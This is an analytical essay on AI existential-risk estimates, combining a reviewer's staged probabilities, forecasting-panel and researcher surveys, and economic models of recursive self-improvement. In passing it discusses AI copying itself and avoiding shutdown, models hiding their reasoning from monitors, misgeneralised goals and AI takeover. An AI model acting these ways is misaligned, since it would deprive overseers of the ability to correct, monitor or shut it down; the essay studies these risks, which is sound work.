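A critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also argues that alignment is fairly easy, but with less confidence. The reviewer, a blogger, gives ordinary training a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophic misalignment, and reaches a low total by adding other ways in which the disaster could fail to happen. There is a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents. If ordinary training fails, there is a 70% chance that better alignment methods succeed. If those fail too, there is a 60% chance that people shut the AI down after a near miss, and beyond that a 20% chance that it could not kill or disempower everyone anyway. The disaster happens only if all five fail, so its probability is

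0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%.

The reviewer first gave the last stage a 70% chance of going wrong, then raised it to 80% after learning that powerful AI models could probably run on an ordinary PC. The product would be 2.3% with the 70% figure.

The 2.6% covers only misaligned AI. The reviewer adds about 8% for people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. The total is about 10%, which is at the upper end of what counts as a low estimate.

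Two of the five stages clearly depend on time. The reviewer expects "years where the AI can help us work on alignment", and is optimistic about better alignment methods partly for that reason. These methods include building lie detectors, putting a system in simulated situations where it believes it could get away with something, and repeating experiments on identical copies. The reviewer's hope for a shutdown depends on near misses worse than Chernobyl, followed by a public decision to stop. People would need time to establish what had gone wrong and agree on a response.

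The next table shows what happens to the product if speed weakens these two safeguards or removes them. The altered figures are illustrative.

| What has to go wrong | As given | Depends on time? | Two safeguards weakened | Two safeguards lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% | No | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% | Little | 30% | 30% |
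| Better alignment methods fail | 30% | Yes | 60% | 100% |
| Nobody shuts the AI down after a near miss | 40% | Yes | 80% | 100% |
| The AI can kill or disempower everyone | 80% | Partly | 80% | 80% |
| All five | 2.6% | | 10.4% | 21.6% |

If the 2.6% covers all futures, it is consistent with an *R* of 10.4% only if *f* is 25% or less, and with an *R* of 21.6% only if *f* is 12% or less. Both limits assume that gradual progress carries no risk. If the 2.6% covers only futures with gradual progress, an *f* of 20% would raise the total risk to 4.1% with the lower *R* or 6.4% with the higher one.

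These figures still assume that ordinary training works as well in the fast branch as elsewhere. That may be fair for compressed progress. But after a jump to an unfamiliar kind of system, the chance that ordinary training fails might be 60% instead of 30%, and with the other two safeguards gone the product would be 43%.

### Safeguards that fail together

The review argues that uncertainty about the five stages favours survival, because catastrophe requires all of them to go wrong. Even if each stage had a 90% chance of going wrong, and the stages failed independently, the chance that all five did would be only 59%. If a single cause decided all of them, the chance would be 90%.

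Speed could be such a cause. Suppose the fast branch has a 20% probability, and the two time-dependent safeguards fail independently within each branch. The figures below are invented, but their averages match the reviewer's.

| | Fast branch | Gradual branch | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better alignment methods fail | 90% | 15% | 30% |
| Nobody shuts the AI down | 100% | 25% | 40% |
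| Both happen | 90% | 3.75% | 21% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 12%, but the correct figure is 21%, because most of the joint failures happen in the fast branch. Using 21% raises the reviewer's total from 2.6% to 4.5%, although none of the individual averages has changed.

The size of the error depends on how much speed affects each safeguard. With two branches it is

*f* × (1 − *f*) × (difference in the first failure rate) × (difference in the second).

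In the example this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 9 percentage points. If speed doesn't affect one of the safeguards, the difference for that safeguard is zero and multiplying the averages is correct. If safety research keeps pace, as Shah expects, the first difference will be smaller.

The reviewer says that each probability is conditional on the others not working out, which is the right way to set up the multiplication. But this conditioning makes the 40% harder to defend. In the example, 60% of the futures in which alignment methods fail are fast ones, and in those nobody manages a shutdown, so the conditional probability that a shutdown fails is 70%. The reviewer cites the public reaction to Chernobyl as a reason for optimism about shutdown, but that reaction is weak evidence about a world where researchers have just run out of time.

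### Which ways of surviving need time

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sorts the ways humanity could survive into four groups. Scientific barriers or a worldwide ban could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If neither does, extremely powerful AI might have no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that had one. The paper treats these as layers of protection, and humanity survives if any one of them holds.

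A scientific barrier would require no effort from anyone, but it is less likely if progress is fast, because AI would have just made years of progress in months. The barrier would have to appear after that burst and before AI became dangerous.

A ban needs the most time. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents could bring one about if they were large enough, clearly the fault of an AI and impossible to blame on a feature engineers could easily fix. In one of their scenarios, a system able to destroy a small city appears in 2030 and a system able to destroy humanity in 2040. At ten times the pace, governments would have one year between the two to agree on a worldwide ban and enforce it. In the scenario, however, safety technology prevents the disaster in 2030, so nobody sees a reason for a ban.

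People can quickly detect and disable dangerous systems if they have built the tools in advance. But new AI abilities can make old tools ineffective, and Cappelen and colleagues expect periods of danger and safety to alternate. Fast progress could bring as many dangerous periods as slow progress would, with less time to get through each one.

Alignment needs the least time if training works on the first attempt. It also requires less than people often suppose, because an AI that was indifferent to humanity would be enough. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that indifference would last. They argue that AI systems will compete with people for resources and control, and that if a company built an AI that just studied mathematics on its own, the company would then build a more useful one.

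One of their examples is a moderate optimist who gives each layer a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones fail, which makes the risk 6.25%. Suppose that in the fast branch the chances of a barrier and of a ban each fall to 10% and the chance of successful detection falls to 25%, while alignment stays at 50%. The risk is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 30%. To get *R* down to 5% with the other layers this weak, she would have to be about 92% confident in alignment. Their definition of doom differs somewhat from existential catastrophe as used here. It covers a few thousand years, but leaves out a future in which AI rules the world and people remain free in their personal lives.

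### From weaker systems to stronger ones

That much confidence in alignment has to come from experience with systems weaker than the ones in question. Yudkowsky and Soares, who deny that such experience carries over to stronger systems, imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might have come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and any of these would lead it to paint the barn. The differences would show only once the AI was clever enough to find better ways of getting what it liked, and by then its developers might be unable to correct it.

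The reviewer replies that developers, unlike evolution, can train a system in many different environments and punish any move towards taking power especially heavily. The result might still be slightly misaligned, but few imperfect goals require conquering the world, just as most people have ambitions and never try to conquer it. The reviewer also points out that AI models had written out their reasoning without ever seriously considering a takeover, though they weren't yet clever enough to hide such thoughts. Newer models could overturn this evidence, and it will become weaker as models get better at hiding their thoughts.

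For much stronger systems, the reviewer uses the example of a dog called Fluffy, who takes a pill that makes him 10,000 times smarter than the smartest person who ever lived. Training him with treats beforehand might not determine how he behaves afterwards. But he might well stay friendly if he became smarter in steps, and at each step his owners could read his thoughts, edit his brain and get help from a moderately intelligent Fluffy.

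This reply fits compressed progress much better than a jump, which would leave no intermediate generations of AI to help. Even if progress comes in gradual steps, a commenter on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* thinks it is reasonable to hope that each generation can be used to align the next, but that this hope doesn't justify putting the risk of failure below 1%. For that, the commenter wants a concrete proposal and an argument that it would work.

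## What forecasting panels and surveys assign

Most of the people in the last three sections gave one total risk estimate or none, so others have to infer how much risk they see in fast progress. Surveys can measure this more directly by having the same people estimate the risk at different speeds of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports one such survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026 as the ninth wave of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. When the panel started in 2025, it had more than 300 experts from AI research, economics, industry and policy, about 1,400 members of the public, and 60 superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts.

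### Risk under slow and rapid progress

The institute described two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For each scenario, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers and how much higher they are in the rapid scenario.

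| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5 |

If an expert's estimates for 2100 matched both medians, her overall estimate would fall between 2% and 10%, assuming that intermediate speeds carried an intermediate risk. Each ten percentage points of probability she moved from the slow scenario to the rapid one would raise her overall estimate by 0.8 points. The institute's summary gives these conditional medians only for experts, so it doesn't show how much rapid progress adds to the superforecasters' estimates.

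The fivefold rise also compares two medians, so, like a product of medians, it may differ from the rise that most individual experts expect.

These figures can't be used as estimates of existential catastrophe. They cover an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people, even if civilisation recovered, but not a future in which AI systems took permanent control without killing anyone.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. Superforecasters do expect smaller disasters, giving a median 70% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts' median was 62% and the public's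 was 35%. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave it a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

That timing is a problem for anyone relying on warnings in the rapid scenario, where AI matches the best humans by 2030. But the dates cover every speed of progress, and an early disaster is presumably more likely if progress is rapid. Governments may also act before a disaster happens. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government used its existing export-control powers to suspend foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't meet the survey's definition because Anthropic had already released the models.

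### A level of ability by a date

The rapid scenario specifies what AI can do in 2030 but not how it gets there. Developers could reach that level through a series of moderate improvements over about four and a half years from mid-2026, with time to test and repair each system, which would put that future in the gradual branch. If AI were still only a capable assistant in 2030 and then made a jump in 2035, the experts would have had to count that future under slow progress, even though it belongs to the fast branch.

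The 10% figure is therefore an average across the rapid scenario, not an estimate of *R*. An expert might think that half of the futures in that scenario involve fast progress as defined here, and that the other half carry the same 2% risk as the slow scenario. Her *R* for this kind of catastrophe would then have to be 18% for the average to be 10%. If she thought only a quarter of the rapid futures involved fast progress, *R* would have to be 34%.

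The timing of the risk also suggests that many experts weren't thinking mainly of a disaster during takeoff. In the rapid scenario, their median estimate rises from 1% in 2030 to 5% in 2050 and 10% in 2100, so about half of the risk comes more than twenty years after AI has matched the best humans. Someone who mainly feared the scenario in *AI 2027*, where people lose control within months of automating research, would put much more of the risk near the beginning. The later risk fits better with misuse, conflict or a slow loss of control.

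In a 2025 wave, the institute also asked each expert on the panel to predict what share of panel members, looking back in December 2030, would choose each of several scenarios as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted that 28% would choose the slow scenario and 23% the rapid one, in which AI can write prize-winning novels, do years of research in days or weeks, and develop cures for cancer by itself. These figures are not plain probabilities, although people often cite the second as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The institute reworded its report after readers pointed this out.

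An expert could answer 23% because she thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will agree progress was rapid. She could also be certain that progress will be moderate and expect 23% of her colleagues to misjudge it. If her answer is the average of the shares she considers possible, she could put the chance that a majority will choose the rapid scenario anywhere from zero to 46%. A majority is at least 50% of the votes, so a chance above 46% would bring the average above 23%.

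Even a majority vote wouldn't mean the scenario had come true, because panel members only have to choose the closest of three descriptions. The panel's answers about AGI suggest a lower probability for the full scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the April and May 2026 wave, defines AGI as a system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the price. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Someone who held those views would give a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and should give a considerably lower chance of an even more demanding level of ability by 2030.

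### The tournament of 2022 and the 0.12% estimate

Much lower figures come from the institute's earlier work. From June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, it ran a tournament in which people estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* puts their median for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity at 2.13%.

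The experts may have been unusually worried. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. About half of the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones who took such risks most seriously.

Estimates of small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that people gave estimates about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, and among experts, who mostly had settled views. But even a tenfold effect on a superforecaster's answer would change her ceiling on *R* tenfold.

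In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had eleven experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks they read background material, held video calls and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

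The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't explain this, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

Part of the disagreement was about speed. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to go far beyond human ability in every relevant field. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly,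 which would make rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the precedent of humans, whose arrival drove many large animals to extinction.

The 405-year difference only partly reflects views about takeoff. AI could become far more capable than people within months and still do what they wanted, in which case humans might remain the main force for centuries. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond, all of which affect *R* more than *f*.

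If the total risk is 0.12%, the branch risk *R* can be at most 0.12% divided by *f*. If *f* is 10%, *R* can be at most 1.2%, so humanity would need at least a 98.8% chance of surviving very fast progress. If *R* is 30%, *f* can be at most 0.4%. A sceptic who gives powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 would then have to believe that fast progress accompanies its arrival in fewer than one case in 200. The only way to avoid both positions is to choose values in between, such as an *f* of 2% and an *R* below 6%.

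Some sceptics may hold such a view for good reasons, and many considered their own forecasts worryingly high. But the cruxes they chose suggest that news about AI's abilities wouldn't change their forecasts much. Progress in many individual abilities was a weak crux for both groups. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, the group that measures AI abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between their forecasts by only about 1.2 points.

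The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the sceptics' optimism about this century therefore depends on change being slow, although the longer question also covers milder outcomes.

### A record of underestimating AI

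By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the short-range forecasts from the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they weren't simply biased towards expecting little change.

The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 may turn out to be too low as well. METR's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time. When the record was 1.5 hours, the institute asked what it would be by the end of the year, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

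A forecaster with this record should probably expect capable AI sooner. She should also give somewhat more probability to very fast progress. The evidence for that is weaker, because AI can beat forecasts year after year while still improving slowly enough for people to test each step.

How much the accuracy check should change a forecaster's risk estimate depends on why the estimate was low. Take two hypothetical forecasters who both arrive at the superforecasters' 0.38%. The first gives fast progress a 1% chance and puts the risk at 30% if it happens and 0.08% if it doesn't. If she raises the chance of fast progress to 5%, her total risk rises to about 1.6%. The second gives fast progress a 10% chance and puts the risk at 1% if it happens and 0.31% if it doesn't. If she raises the chance to 50%, also a fivefold increase, her total rises to only about 0.66%.

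Nobody can check the risk figures themselves. The forecasts that the institute scored covered less than three years, and predicting the results of AI tests is a different skill from predicting whether people would survive a takeoff. Superforecasters and experts scored equally on these questions, though the experts' estimates of extinction risk were much higher. This undermines a common argument for the lower figures, that superforecasters are better at forecasting. In the tournament, people who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower risks, but that skill may not carry over to predicting AI.

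Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI more than experts have. The institute asked its panel in 2025 and again in 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' median date for AGI is now 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The forecasters who gave estimates such as 0.38% or 0.12% therefore did so when they expected less of AI.

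### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the average was 18.3%.

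The previous survey, reported by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, polled 2,778 researchers. For the same question, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered. The median has doubled in a little over a year, while the mean has risen by only about two points.

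A median of 10% is at the top of the range of low estimates, and it limits *R* only if *f* is above 10%. The spread is more informative than the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the latest survey as 1%, 10% and 25%. The quarter of researchers at 1% or below face the same tight limits as the sceptics in the earlier sections, while the quarter at 25% or above can hold almost any view about fast progress.

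Survey estimates of the speed of AI progress also depend on wording. In the latest survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. But when AI Impacts asked about machines being able to do every occupation, the date was 2098, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. Portfolio reports that the survey team couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap. Estimates of how quickly AI will pass beyond human level should allow for errors of this size if they rely on such surveys, since in the fast scenario this takes months.

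Researchers also disagree about whether speed is bad. AI Impacts asked them which worldwide pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. About 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The question didn't cover several years of progress happening within months, which even someone who wants somewhat faster development might fear. Still, at least a third of these researchers either don't share the view, common on the institute's panel, that faster progress makes disaster more likely, or think its benefits outweigh the danger.

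Only about one in ten of the people invited took part, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Self-selection can change the results a lot. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the average answer before the event was 50.5%.

A smaller, more recent poll by the technology news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI self-improvement in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 26% thought AI could already speed up its own development with little human help, and another 21% expected this within two years. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it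 not at all plausible. These answers don't translate into probabilities, because one person may call a 5% chance "very plausible" and another may save the phrase for 60%.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that nearly 70% of the same researchers thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough. That belief can support either a low or a high *f*. Superintelligence may be far away if breakthroughs are rare, but a breakthrough that does arrive could cause a jump.

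Interviews are more useful for understanding the reasons behind such answers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 interviews, the researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, which is the critics' main argument about fast progress.

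Many of the same people doubted that progress would become explosive. In 16 interviews they mentioned technical limits, most often a shortage of computing power, though only two researchers clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One researcher thought it would take a "quantum leap". Company researchers told Field and colleagues that they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong, and that "deep believers" often leave universities to join these companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies have investors to impress.

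Half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies that build AI capable of doing AI research to keep it for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release it. If the first group is right, customers and outside researchers would lose the chance to find faults in these systems, as happens in the scenario *AI 2027*.

The 20 out of 25 result is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar terms, and asked them specifically about automated research. Portfolio cites a study that let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their main worry in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. Both results can be right, because people may consider a danger severe when asked about it even if it isn't the first one they think of.

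### Figures that don't combine

Combining *f* from one of these surveys with a total from another would mix different groups' estimates. The next table gives each group's median total and the highest risk that the group could assign to that outcome in the fast branch if *f* is 10% for the same period.

| Group | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median | Highest risk in the fast branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
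| Superforecasters, 2022 | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | 21% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3.8% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% | No limit |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | None | 5% | 50% |
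| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | None | 10% | No limit |

The 10% is only an example, since none of the medians in the table comes with a matching estimate of *f*. Dividing the AI researchers' latest 10% by the panel's 23% for rapid progress would not give a meaningful upper limit on *R* (it would be 43%), because the two numbers come from different people, and the first has no deadline while the second refers to 2030. The 23% is also a predicted share of votes about a level of ability, not the probability of the fast branch.

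Even within one survey, the safe method is to calculate each person's result before taking the median. In its ninth wave, the institute divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was about 67% if AI progresses rapidly and about 30% if it progresses slowly. A survey could measure the risk from very fast progress in the same way. It would ask each person for *f* and *R*, using one definition of "fast", one outcome and one deadline, and multiply each person's two answers before combining the results.

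## Evidence on how likely the fast branch is

None of these surveys included a question about *f* itself, so a forecaster has to estimate it from evidence about how AI develops. Forecasters now have a fair amount of evidence on compressed progress, because AI companies have begun to report how much of their research AI does and economists have built models based on those reports. There is less evidence on jumps, and some of it comes from the history of other technologies.

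### Why the dividing line is 1

Whether fully automated research speeds itself up depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Let *A* be software efficiency and *S* the total research effort so far, in units that make both equal to 1 on the day AI takes over all of the research. By definition, each doubling of *S* brings *r* doublings of *A*, so

*A* = *S*^*r*,

where ^ means "to the power of". With a fixed number of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to *A*, and so is the rate at which new effort arrives. The percentage growth of *S* is then proportional to *A*/*S*. Efficiency grows *r* times as fast as *S* in percentage terms, and *S* equals *A*^(1/*r*), so

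pace of progress = starting pace × *A*^(1 − 1/*r*).

The exponent is positive if *r* is above 1, zero if *r* is 1 and negative if *r* is below 1, which is why acceleration requires *r* to be above 1.

Take an *r* of 1.5 and suppose that efficiency is growing sixfold a year when AI takes over. The exponent is one third, so the pace rises with the cube root of efficiency. For the pace to rise tenfold, efficiency has to rise a thousandfold. Adding up the time that each small gain takes gives

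time = 3 × (1 − 0.1) / ln 6 ≈ 1.5 years.

About two months later the formula gives infinite efficiency, so it must stop describing reality before then.

The thousandfold gain would be hard to achieve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Automated researchers would have to exceed that seven-year gain in 18 months, without any extra chips. If efficiency started out growing only threefold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, the same acceleration would take about two and a half years to produce a thousandfold gain.

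The table shows how much depends on *r*. Each row starts from sixfold yearly growth.

| *r* | Pace after a thousandfold gain in efficiency | Time to reach that gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 times the starting pace | about 10 years |
| 1 | unchanged | 3.9 years |
| 1.2 | 3 times | 2.3 years |
| 1.5 | 10 times | 1.5 years |
| 1.9 | 26 times | 1.1 years |

These rows are based on the assumption that handing the research over to AI does not itself change the pace, which is probably too cautious. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of people. If the handover immediately made progress ten times faster and *r* were 0.8, efficiency would rise a thousandfold in about a year, although progress would be slowing the whole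 time. An *r* below 1 therefore rules out a self-sustaining explosion but not the fast branch.

### How well anyone knows *r*

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared the growth of research effort with the growth of efficiency in three areas of AI. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one is entirely above 1. An older estimate for computer chess has a central estimate of 0.83.

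The true value may be lower, because software and chips improved together in the years these estimates cover, and some of the apparent software gains may have depended on having more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* would then be smaller. It could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training and treat a more capable AI as if it were only a larger number of ordinary ones. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

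Chan and colleagues' own figure of 1.5 years also depends on their assumption, based on the average of the three areas, that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economic models usually assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, an obstacle that Chan and colleagues themselves list. If the pace only doubled and *r* stayed at their average of about 1.4, efficiency would have to rise roughly 4,000-fold to make progress ten times faster, compared with about 360-fold in their calculation. By their method, the process would take nearly two years.

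### Chips, people and waiting

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time.

Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If researchers can test an idea only in an experiment nearly as large as the biggest training runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of useful experiments a month, however many AI researchers it has. More efficient software doesn't help, because the biggest runs grow too, and the experiments have to grow with them. The limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion can't happen under those conditions. But researchers already predict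 the results of large runs from much smaller ones, and AI might get better at doing so. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this.

A shortage of data could hold back a narrower range of abilities. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. AI research can do without much of that text, since an AI agent can change code, run it and see whether the result is better. An agent can't check a new idea in biology that way. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate without faster progress in the broad ones, and that would add little to *f*, which concerns general ability.

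Tasks that only people can do limit how much AI can speed up work. If people still had to do a tenth of a job at their old speed, the whole job could go at most ten times faster. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review is already the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The limit rises if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes an economic model in which sufficiently fast automation more than offsets the slowdown from the tasks that remain. In the same model, an economy just past the threshold for explosive growth may take many decades to show such growth.

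The last friction is time. The equation for *r* assumes that every improvement feeds back immediately, but improvements have to pass from one AI system to the next, and large training runs can take three months or more. Toby Ord calls the length of this feedback loop the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he shows that if the generation time has a lower limit above zero, efficiency can't become infinite by any date, because only a finite number of finite improvements can happen before then.

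If the first doubling of efficiency takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, efficiency would become infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the pace instead settles at one doubling every three months. That is eight times the original pace and could continue for a long time. Ord expects something like this, with research moving from a steady human pace to a much faster machine pace and eventually levelling off as the possible improvements run out.

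So his argument counts strongly against the most extreme explosions but only weakly against compressed progress. He also warns that we can't tell which kind of growth is under way from a few months of rising growth rates. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be faster than exponential, but growth that kept rising this way would not reach infinity in a finite time.

### Why 49% of simulations is not a 49% chance

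The usual models measure all research labour on one scale, so in these models enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) considers that implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it has already taken over.

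An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve, and each has its own version of *r* that must be above 1. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes very good at the tasks it can already do, but the tasks only humans can do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

Karthik Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, here the length of task that AI completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. These estimates give a return of 3.45, well above 1. The return for efficiency is much closer to 1, at 1.07, because he estimates that efficiency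 grows about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold.

All these inputs are uncertain, so he drew 200,000 random combinations of them from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%.

Tadepalli says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. The data describe past AI development and come from different periods. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and including it would lower the share. It leaves out full automation and AI with better research judgement than any person, either of which could raise the share.

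Another reason not to use 49% as a value for *f* is that an explosion in this model means only that progress keeps accelerating, however slowly. With an *r* of 1.07, the earlier formula implies that efficiency must rise by a factor of about two quadrillion before the pace is ten times faster, and progress would hit physical limits long before that. If the lower of the two returns in each draw follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the median and interval that Tadepalli reports, it exceeds 1.5 in only about 16% of the draws.

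The simulations are more useful for showing that growth in efficiency is important to measure. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws where that growth was slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it was fastest. Published estimates of that growth differ by a factor of ten, so better figures from the companies could greatly raise or lower a careful forecaster's estimate of how likely an explosion is.

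### How strong the loop is now

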